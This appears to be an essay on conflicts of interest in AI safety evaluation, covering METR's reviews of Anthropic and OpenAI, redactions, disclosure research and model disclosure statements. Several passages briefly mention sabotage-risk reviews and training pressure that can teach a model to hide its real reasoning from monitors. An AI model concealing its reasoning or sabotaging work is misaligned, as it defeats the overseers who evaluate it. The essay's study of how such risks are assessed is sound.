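An evaluator who has secured the right to publish can still weaken a report by dropping a criticism before the company sees it. Readers rarely find out, because they see only the finished text. METR has been unusually open about this. It has explained how its relationships with AI companies affected what it wrote and has published records of how some of its reviews changed between drafts.

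### METR's account of its working relationships

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they used internally, to judge whether those agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each one which confidential facts it could release, and in May published a report covering all four, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

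In a note to the report, METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected the project. A company could withdraw from the project without the public finding out, up until it approved the release of its information. METR also set a relatively high bar for disputing redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

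Most of these choices have respectable reasons. Careful researchers routinely leave out weak and irrelevant claims, and comparisons can mislead if the companies have supplied different evidence. But METR might not have held a flattering claim to the same standard. Avoiding comparisons also most benefits the company that would have come out worst. And because companies could leave silently, readers cannot know whether another one took part and withdrew when it saw where the work was heading.

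Three months later, in the report on the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues similarly admitted that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and edited the text and negotiated redactions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It also commented on the rest of the text, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They did not list those changes, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for clearer wording or for a more favorable account.

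METR stood by its conclusions in both cases. This is believable, because a researcher can soften her tone without changing a finding, and both reports are uncomfortable reading for the companies. But METR is vouching for its own judgement, and the advisers in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment judged their own bias poorly. Emphasis also matters, because most readers of a long report remember the points it stressed.

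Critics replied that such arrangements are not fully independent. A reader of METR's online summary wrote that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The same reader thought METR had left out unflattering claims to preserve its relationships. METR said it left them out because they were weak and marginal, though it mentioned them when explaining how relationships had affected its work. In an online discussion of the August report, another critic argued that no other industry would call an investigation independent if its subject could cut the text and refuse to invite the investigators back. This critic praised the researchers and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Others objected that the investigators could address only seven agreed questions.

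The critics are right to object to the word "independent" in the August report's title. The investigators reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI limited what they could examine and publish. It would be more accurate to call the conclusions independent and the investigation restricted. Even with those limits, the investigation was much more informative than OpenAI's account alone.

### Depending on access and having friends

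Both of METR's admissions concern its relationships with companies and don't mention friendship, although METR has acknowledged elsewhere that some of its staff have close personal ties to people at AI companies. An organisation's dependence on a developer's goodwill and its staff's friendships with people there can each exist without the other.

Dependence on access affects everyone who works on a report, including people who have never met the developer's staff, so replacing an author does not reduce it. It favours the managers who decide whether to invite the evaluator back. Friendship affects individual authors and favours their friends, who may disagree with those managers. Recusal can deal with a friendship, but addressing an organisation's need for access requires a contract or a law that the company cannot withdraw from at will.

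METR's reasoning in August also mixes two motives that Thompson's definition would separate. If developers stop inviting outsiders, people will learn less about future incidents, which is a legitimate concern for an evaluator whose job is to inform them. METR would also lose access it needs for its own work, which is a secondary interest. Both are reasons for the same soft wording, so METR itself may find it hard to say which one prevailed. Concern for the public is also a flawed reason to soften a report, because there will always be a next investigation to protect. An evaluator who softens each report for the sake of later ones may never write the candid report that the access was meant to allow.

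### A list of faults that got shorter

Comparing drafts can show whether findings were softened, but only if someone recorded why the drafts changed. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report alongside an outside review by METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed that the risk was low and listed the faults it had found in the argument. According to a footnote in the review, an earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3.

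The list therefore fell from 23 issues to 12. Some of the final 12 were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original ones. METR may also have moved some issues from significant to minor, which would not show in the totals.

One explanation is that Anthropic fixed the faults. METR wrote that the published risk report addressed many of its earlier objections, and it described one important fix. It had asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning, since such pressure can teach a model to hide its real reasons. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Even after this correction, METR listed a significant issue about hidden reasoning in its final review.

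METR may also have been wrong about some points and withdrawn them once Anthropic explained. Or it may have softened its criticism during two months of friendly discussion. According to a footnote, Anthropic's publication review, the final check for confidential information, did not lead METR to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But most of the discussion took place between August 20, when METR received the draft, and October 26, the date of the version it assessed. The footnote does not cover any changes METR made in that period.

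The list would probably have shrunk even if nobody had felt any pressure, because companies challenge criticism and leave praise alone. Suppose an evaluator's draft lists 20 faults, 4 of them by mistake, and misses 4 real ones. The company points out the 4 mistakes and she removes them, but nobody mentions the 4 she missed. Her report now lists 16 faults when there are 20, although every change she made was correct.

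Reviewers who help improve a report end up judging their own advice. Some METR staff commented informally on early drafts of Anthropic's risk report before the official review began, and METR's later suggestions shaped the final version. This probably made the report better, but it also gave METR a reason to like the result. A company could also look more careful than it was if readers saw only the version its reviewer had helped improve.

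Readers cannot tell from the totals alone which of these explanations applies. For each issue that disappeared, they would need the original wording, the date, who asked for the change and why, and the passage or evidence that resolved it. If the developer fixed a problem, the new passage will be in its report, and an evaluator who made a mistake can explain it. The worrying cases are criticisms that became milder without new evidence.

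METR came close to keeping such a record five months later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR sent Anthropic a first review on February 25, Anthropic revised its report, and METR reviewed the revised version. METR published both reviews. An appendix to the second lists the issues METR had removed since the first, two significant and six minor, with their original wording. One significant issue was that Anthropic should say more clearly which abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. Readers can check the revised report to see whether Anthropic fixed this.

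METR also labelled points that it had dropped after private correspondence with Anthropic and noted where it had downgraded an issue from significant to minor. Readers cannot check those decisions, because Anthropic's explanations are not in its report, but they know which ones to be cautious about. In the correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems.

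### Harsh reviews that agree with the company

METR's later reviews suggest that its need for access has not made it timid. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the company. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use without any credible sign of such automation.

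Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* pointed out that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was nearly zero. The survey's title and introduction also made clear that the company wanted to use it to decide whether to rule out a dangerous level of ability.

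Five employees at first gave less reassuring answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of it. METR called this a significant issue in its original review, but removed it from the updated one because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR recommended that readers use the original review, which describes the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This was a good decision because, although a company deserves credit for fixing a mistake, readers also need to know what it would have published without a reviewer.

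In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes again agreed that the risk was low but found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They based their agreement mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

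Anthropic could have vetoed the May review and the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it didn't. It had also let METR say publicly that the May review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review never appeared. These reviews are good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on, and that Anthropic will sometimes let it. They can't show how much harsher a reviewer that didn't depend on Anthropic would have been.

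METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low in all five of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, from October 2025 to November 2026. It may have been right each time. But it is easier to tell a company that its argument is poor than that its model is dangerous, because the company can rewrite a poor argument without delaying a product. Disagreeing with a company's overall conclusion will be a harder test of METR's willingness to criticise.

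METR's grading scale makes this harder to see. In these reviews, an issue is "critical" only if it would make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion for its own reasons, so it called no issue critical, regardless of how badly Anthropic had argued. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence, it would probably have called some issues critical unless Anthropic had supplied enough further evidence. Two grades would be clearer, one for whether the conclusion is true and one for whether Anthropic's own evidence supports it.

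### Redaction statements

Removing confidential facts from a report can also hide criticism, so METR usually states whether a company removed any. Some of these statements reveal more than others. For Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, METR examined the passages that the company had cut. It considered what kind of information they contained, whether the stated reason fitted, whether Anthropic had reasonably balanced confidentiality against the public's interest, and whether the cuts affected any of METR's disagreements. In March 2026 it found five cuts and broadly accepted them, but thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm.

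The *Frontier Risk Report* was less informative on this point. METR told readers that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed except where noted. It later explained that what counted as important was a subjective judgement, and that companies had removed some interesting details supporting its main claims without any note in the text.

The largest known cuts came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a post reprinted with Chan and Huamani's article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying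 the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

The table shows what companies could do to METR's text before publication and what METR reported afterwards.

| METR's publication | Company's power over the text | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Check for confidential information | Anthropic changed nothing |
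| March 2026 review | Redact or veto | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
| Frontier Risk Report | Redact its own non-public information | Companies removed some supporting details without a note |
| May 2026 review | Redact or veto | No redactions |
| Hugging Face report | Redact non-public information | METR noted important cuts and edited emphasis and tone |
| October 2026 review | Redact or veto | No redactions; minor changes to wording and method |
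| November 2026 assessment | Redact non-public information | Anthropic cut most of the most informative evidence |

A company's formal power over a review is a poor guide to how much it will cut. Anthropic held a veto over three of these reviews and cut very little from them, then removed far more from the November assessment, which contained more of its secrets. McCandlish's reasons are plausible, but heavy redaction makes an evaluator's personal ties matter more, because readers who can't check the evidence for a lenient judgement have to trust the people who saw it.

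### Checking a draft

An evaluator can make softening of her findings easier to detect by preparing for it before she starts. The evidence for each step below comes from both METR's experience and research on other professions.

An evaluator can decide in advance what would count as a bad result. Before she opens her former flatmate's safety report, she could write down that any central test needs at least three runs, with a record of every failure. That sets the standard before she knows whether he met it. In 2025, METR gave Anthropic a list of the assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on and asked the company to confirm each one. METR published the list but not the answers. On July 28, 2026, the day before its researchers first arrived at OpenAI, METR published an outline of the questions a thorough outside investigation of AI misbehaviour should answer, so readers can compare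 the outline with what OpenAI allowed. If an unforeseen problem turns up, the evaluator can add a new standard, as long as she records when and why.

**An evaluator should record her verdict before discussing it with the company.** She will often need to ask factual questions first, such as how many times the team ran a test. She should then write down each fault, how serious it is and her overall judgement, and give a dated copy to someone outside the project. The employee survey shows why the order matters. METR warned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form, and that Anthropic had followed up only with the five employees whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in that case, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. An evaluator who discusses only her criticisms with a company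 is in a similar position to those employees.

Members of a team should record their verdicts separately. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* noted that METR's staff had some disagreements over the November assessment. If each person's first verdict is on file, a manager can see whether people changed their minds because of evidence or deferred to whoever was most confident or most anxious to please the company.

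A researcher writing about a friend's work should log each change to her draft and who asked for it. Suppose the draft calls the lack of a second test run "a serious gap". If the developer runs the test again and the model passes, she can record that the gap was fixed and remove the criticism. If she missed a second run reported in an appendix, she should record her mistake. If her friend's manager asks her to write "a limitation" instead but offers no new evidence, she should keep her wording. She should also log requests from her own superiors. The March 2026 review is a good model for the published version of the log, although its list of removed issues omits who proposed each change.

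She should also list the criticisms she considered and left out, because people reviewing her draft won't see them. She can note whether she omitted each one because it was unproven, irrelevant or merely awkward, then check whether she kept equally weak compliments. The list need not be published, but a colleague should read it. Like the loan officers in Argentina, she may be franker if she expects someone else to see her records.

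**It helps to have someone without ties read the draft.** This person should see the recorded verdict and the log first, since a polished draft may persuade them before they notice what was left out. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that peer reviewers tend to be generous even to a colleague's colleague, so the reader should probably come from outside the evaluator's usual circle. Confidentiality can limit who may read a draft. In 2025 Anthropic at first let only a small team at METR see its draft, and METR later obtained permission to involve the rest of its core staff. Naming an outside reader in the original agreement is easier than asking for one after a dispute has started.

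The independent reader also needs a way to test what the company says. After Anthropic completed METR's checklist, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. The idea is sound, but METR had managed to interview only one volunteer by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview can't provide much assurance.

**An evaluator can check whether she would use the same words about a company she disliked.** DePaulo and Bell's participants were blunter about paintings that the artist did not care about. To look for the same difference in her draft, she can replace the developer's name with a rival's and reread it. If "needs further work" now looks too weak, it was too weak for the developer too. A sentence that now seems unfair may mean that she has been too harsh on the rival in the past.

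She should apply the test to praise as well. In August, Wijk and colleagues thanked OpenAI for being very forthcoming, in the same footnote that described how relationships had affected their decisions. They had reason to, since OpenAI had invited them back twice and given them more data. An evaluator can make such praise more credible by stating what the company did and leaving out adjectives. Defining grades such as "significant" also helps, because each grade then has to mean the same thing for every company.

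When a company removes evidence from a public report, the evaluator should state the company's reason, the kind of evidence removed, which conclusions depend on it, and whether it made her more or less worried. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen examples, withheld from the public version of Anthropic's report, that made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they had not disclosed this, readers might have assumed that the withheld evidence was reassuring. If a company will not allow even a description of a cut, the evaluator can say that she disagrees, or lower the confidence she expresses in public to what the published evidence supports.

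A team on a short visit may not have time for all this. If so, it should prioritize the dated verdict and the log, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards. An outsider can check the wording after publication, and the evaluator can correct it if the outsider finds she was too kind.

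## Telling readers about ties

Readers who learn that an evaluator has a friend at the developer will wonder whether he influenced her report, however carefully she checked it. Disclosing the friendship lets them take it into account. Disclosure may also deter bad conduct, because someone who expects to disclose a tie may avoid the tie or write more carefully. It also lets others check later whether reviewers with ties reached more favorable verdicts than those without.

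Allowing for a tie is difficult. Cain wrote in his dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, that disclosure works only if readers can estimate how far the tie influenced the author and then correct for it. They must also correct any harm that the disclosure itself causes.

### When a warning makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) reported an experiment with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who acted as either estimators or advisers. The estimators saw six jars of coins from about three feet away for about ten seconds each, and earned up to $5 for guessing a jar's value accurately. The advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators written suggestions.

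Advisers in one group also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while advisers in two other groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in only one of those two groups saw a note, in large bold type, disclosing this conflict. The table gives the average results for jars whose actual value averaged $18.16.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
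|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50. The average guess after disclosure was very accurate only because guesses that were far too high and far too low cancelled out. Estimators made larger errors and earned slightly less than when they knew nothing about the conflict.

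The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. To avoid this problem, the researchers had 261 people in another experiment estimate the prices of four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,000. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

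Advisers may exaggerate more after a disclosure because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel that misleading a listener is more acceptable once the listener has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. In a follow-up study, participants thought it less unethical to mislead someone after disclosing a conflict. In another, some advisers became more restrained because they feared that extreme advice would look suspicious, but a larger number exaggerated more.

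An evaluator with a friend at a developer usually isn't trying to mislead anyone, so she is less likely than these advisers to exaggerate deliberately. Moral licensing is a more plausible danger. Once she has disclosed the friendship, she may feel she has done her duty and check her draft less carefully. Her organisation should therefore require the same checks whether or not it plans to publish the tie.

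Readers also find it hard to ignore a claim once they have seen it. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The warnings did not significantly change how strongly the figures influenced them.

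Laboratory studies disagree about how well disclosure works, as Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* They argue that disclosure tends to work when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A friend's bias is rarely that obvious, especially in a report whose evidence is confidential.

Reputation might restrain advisers better than disclosure. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But developers choose most AI evaluators, so competition could reward leniency as easily as candour.

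### Pressure on the person who hears it

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and paired advisers with choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice to roll for prizes, one of which offered clearly better prizes. Some advisers could win a prize only if the chooser picked the worse die, and most of them recommended it. Of the choosers who received this recommendation, 53% followed it when advisers kept quiet about their interest, compared with 81% when advisers disclosed their interest, although choosers trusted the advice less after disclosure.

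The choosers made their decisions in front of the adviser. After the adviser disclosed that he or she would gain from a particular choice, the choosers felt more pressure to help and more discomfort about refusing, because the disclosure had begun to sound like a request for a favor.

Refusing advice can also seem to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) tested this with 253 ferry passengers, who could take $5 for completing a survey or enter a lottery worth $4.72 on average. When nobody recommended the lottery, 8% chose it. That rose to 20% when the interviewer recommended it, and to 42% when he added that he would get a small bonus if they chose it.

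The same researchers also found this anxiety when people imagined a doctor disclosing that their decision could help his career, so the conflict need not involve money. In this case, however, people said they would be less likely to follow the advice. Refusing a doctor may be harder in person.

Someone who reads a safety report alone feels little of this pressure, but the evaluator's colleagues may feel it in a meeting. If she says that the report's author is a close friend but his test is sound, anyone who disagrees may seem to be accusing her of favouritism. Choosers in the dice experiments felt less pressure when they learned about the conflict from someone else, decided in private or could change their minds later. A manager could therefore tell the reviewers about the friendship before the meeting and ask for their verdicts in writing.

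### Reviewers who took no notice

The best evidence on readers who are under no social pressure comes from a randomised trial at the medical journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports the trial, which covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. About half the reviewers received the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. None of the reviewers knew the authors' names.

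On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who saw the declarations gave an average score of 2.74, and the others gave 2.70. Even when the authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who saw the declaration gave a higher average score (2.96) than those who didn't (2.85), although lower scores were expected. That difference was not statistically significant. The trial was large enough to detect a difference that would matter to the journal's editors.

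Most reviewers who received the declarations remembered seeing them. Reviewers also said that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for them. But nobody had told them how, and John and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to do it. A reviewer might recommend rejection, examine the methods more closely or ask for another expert.

The reviewers may also have had good reason to ignore many of the declarations. Of the 525 manuscripts with a declared conflict, only 115 involved commercial funding, while 140 involved government funding, which is less likely to worry anyone. Reviewers did not mark down the commercially funded papers either, but there were too few to rule out an effect. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against routine disclosure forms than against telling readers that a report's author is a close friend of the person under review.

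### When disclosure helps

Disclosure works better when people can still avoid the conflict. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled, while the people they advised saw only nine dots. When advisers could not avoid being paid for high guesses, disclosure made their advice worse. They overstated the number by an average of 92 dots when the conflict was disclosed and 29 when it was kept secret.

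In the next experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. The share who accepted the conflict fell from 63% when it would stay secret to 33% when they would have to disclose it. The people they advised were also more likely to guess correctly under disclosure (35% compared with 14%). In an experiment where disclosure was voluntary, but the people advised would know if an adviser had chosen to say nothing, advisers were also deterred from accepting the conflict.

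A rule that every report will disclose its authors' close ties may be most useful before work begins, because it gives people a reason to avoid conflicts of interest. An evaluator should not have to end a friendship to avoid disclosing it, but she can refuse a gift, sell her shares or ask for a different assignment. Her manager may also prefer to assign a colleague without ties rather than publish an awkward statement.

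A second opinion can also help. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to an adviser with a conflict of interest when they also heard from one without. This worked only when they received both opinions together, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. An organisation can meet the first two conditions by publishing an independent reviewer's verdict beside its own evaluator's.

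### Open Philanthropy and Holden Karnofsky

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* announced a grant of $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board. Its section on relationships stated that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. He was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

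This disclosure was unusually candid and gave readers a good idea of how close the ties were, but it did not cover what anyone had done about them. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI to be one of the two most suitable organisations, but it did not say whether those advisers included the two who worked at OpenAI, or whether Karnofsky had stepped aside from any part of the decision. Readers therefore could not tell whether anyone without ties had checked the decision.

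Five months later, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such statements and removed most of the old ones. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some had unnecessarily intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees. Staff still had to disclose their relationships to the people who approved grants. Privacy is a good reason not to announce that a junior employee once dated someone who received a small grant, but it is a weaker reason when an organisation gives $30 million to the employer of its director's housemates and the director joins that employer's board.

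Karnofsky later considered working on safety standards for AI companies, and someone asked him online how he would handle his conflict of interest. He replied that his wife had made a pledge, not legally binding, to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares, but had not pledged any of her shares in OpenAI, where she used to work. He often mentioned the conflict in his writing, and regularly disclosed it at the start of meetings if he was not sure the other person knew.

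He added that he might limit himself to advising without formal power, or decide that he could not work on standards at all. He did not say what the shares were worth or who would decide whether his role was acceptable, though he was still exploring his options. People are more likely to notice a tie if they are told in person than if it is listed on a web page, but telling them in person can also make disagreement awkward. It would help if someone else told them before the meeting.

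### Epoch AI's late disclosure

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on FrontierMath. Epoch AI publicly thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" only after that announcement. Readers could not tell from this acknowledgement that OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions.

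After complaints, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* stated that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and could see all the solutions except those to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI had therefore not yet been able to check o3's score on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. It also had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems.

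Epoch AI's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before publicly revealing the company's role. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. However, the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cited an online post saying that more than 60 of them still did not know this after the o3 announcement. Some might have refused to help if they had known, but the apology came only after they had done the work.

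The delay also damaged confidence in the result. Meyer (2025) quoted Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, calling the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine, but said the organisation could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Some people who complained online said they minded the secrecy more than the money.

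Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. Its *Our Funding* page now lists grants with their dates and amounts, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. An evaluator with a friend at a developer can learn from the earlier mistake. She should disclose the friendship when she publishes her findings, before a journalist discovers it, and her organisation should refuse any contract that requires the developer's permission for that disclosure.

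### How to weigh a friend's verdict

Readers who know about a friendship still have to decide how much to discount the reviewer's verdict. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks a new AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A reviewer with no friends at the developer approves 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, while a reviewer with a friend there approves 95% of safe systems and 50% of unsafe ones. Approval from the first reviewer should raise the reader's estimate that the system is safe from 50% to about 82%, but approval from the second should raise it only to about 66%.

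In a hypothetical example, each reviewer examines 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones. The distant reviewer approves 90 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones, so 90 of the 110 approved systems are safe, or 82%. The friendly reviewer approves 95 safe systems and 50 unsafe ones, so 95 of 145 are safe, or 66%. Her approval still raises the chance that a system is safe from 50% to 66%, but it should reassure the reader much less than the distant reviewer's.

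Criticism from the friendly reviewer, however, is slightly stronger evidence of danger than criticism from the distant one, because the friendly reviewer so rarely criticises a safe system. The distant reviewer criticises 80 unsafe systems and 10 safe ones, so a system she criticises has an 89% chance of being unsafe. The friendly reviewer criticises 50 unsafe systems and 5 safe ones, so the chance is 91%.

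A reviewer with a grudge against the company shows the reverse pattern. Suppose he approves only 60% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. The table compares all three reviewers.

| Reviewer | Chance the system is safe after approval | Chance it is unsafe after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Distant | 82% | 89% |
| Friendly | 66% | 91% |
| Hostile | 86% | 69% |

Readers should therefore ask which verdict an author's tie would encourage and give more weight to findings that go against that verdict, rather than simply trusting the whole report less. The friendly reviewer's criticisms are reliable, but she misses half of the unsafe systems, so her failure to mention a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one.

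The calculation changes if the friendship also gives the reviewer better information. If the friendly reviewer knew enough to approve only 15% of unsafe systems, her approval would raise the chance that a system is safe to 86%, more than the distant reviewer's approval would. Her bias may also run the other way if her friend works on safety and would welcome a severe report. Her criticism then deserves some of the discount that her praise would otherwise receive. Readers therefore need to know what the friend does at the company as well as how close the two are.

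An independent check can restore much of the lost confidence. If the friendly and distant reviewers both approve a system without influencing each other, the chance that it is safe rises to about 90%. If the distant reviewer merely read the friend's draft and agreed with it, the chance could stay close to the original 66%. Readers therefore need to know how the organisation checked the friend's work.

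### Protecting people's privacy

A friend at the developer may never have chosen a public role, and a disclosure could embarrass them or make their managers suspicious. Details of a romantic relationship may also reveal someone's sexuality or expose a former partner to harassment. Transformer and METR avoid this problem by not identifying their staff's friends.

Readers need to know whether the friend wrote the work under review or has an unrelated job at the company, but they rarely need the friend's name. "A member of the team that wrote the safety report" is usually enough, though it would identify the friend if the team had only two people. In that case, the organisation can use a broader description, such as "an employee whose work this report assesses", and keep the details in a confidential record.

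The evaluator should show her friend the proposed disclosure before publication. He can correct mistakes and ask her to leave out private details, but he should not be able to hide a tie that readers need to know about. If he cannot accept any useful disclosure, she should step aside before the work begins. Her organisation can then protect his privacy without misleading readers about who judged his work.

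People with public roles can expect less privacy, at least about ties that affect those roles. Readers of a report on Anthropic would reasonably want to know that its author was married to the company's president, but they would not need to know how the couple met or whether they had ever separated.

### A model statement

Many disclosures are too vague to be useful. If an organisation says only that "some of our staff have personal relationships with people at AI companies", readers cannot tell whether a report's main author is married to the head of the team under review or is a casual friend of someone in accounts. A good disclosure describes the tie, how close it is, the work it could have affected and the safeguard the organisation used.

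In the running example, suppose the evaluator helped her colleagues understand her former flatmate's tests but did not judge his safety argument. Her organisation could write:

> One author of this report is a close friend and former flatmate of one of the developer's employees, who helped write the safety report we reviewed. They meet about once a week. The author explained the developer's test methods to our team and drafted the section describing them, but she did not grade the safety argument. A colleague with no personal ties to the developer examined the test records and recorded a verdict before reading her draft. Readers should be more cautious about our favourable comments on the test methods than about our criticisms of them.

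The last sentence gives readers the guidance that the journal's reviewers lacked. It would need to change if the friend had reason to want a harsh report. The organisation, rather than the evaluator, should write the statement, because the evaluator may be tempted to make the friendship sound more distant than it is. The statement should appear near the main conclusion, so that readers who skip the appendices see it.

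If the independent colleague disagreed with her, the organisation should give both views in the statement and explain which one it adopted. If there was no safeguard, the organisation should say so. An admission such as "We had no time to find another reviewer" is embarrassing but useful to readers, and the organisation may start looking earlier next time to avoid repeating it.

Reports whose authors have no relevant ties should say so too, and state which kinds of tie the organisation asked about. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the authors had nothing to disclose or nobody asked them. If a relevant tie begins or comes to light after publication, such as the appointment of an author's spouse to the developer's board, the organisation should add a dated note and leave the original statement in place.
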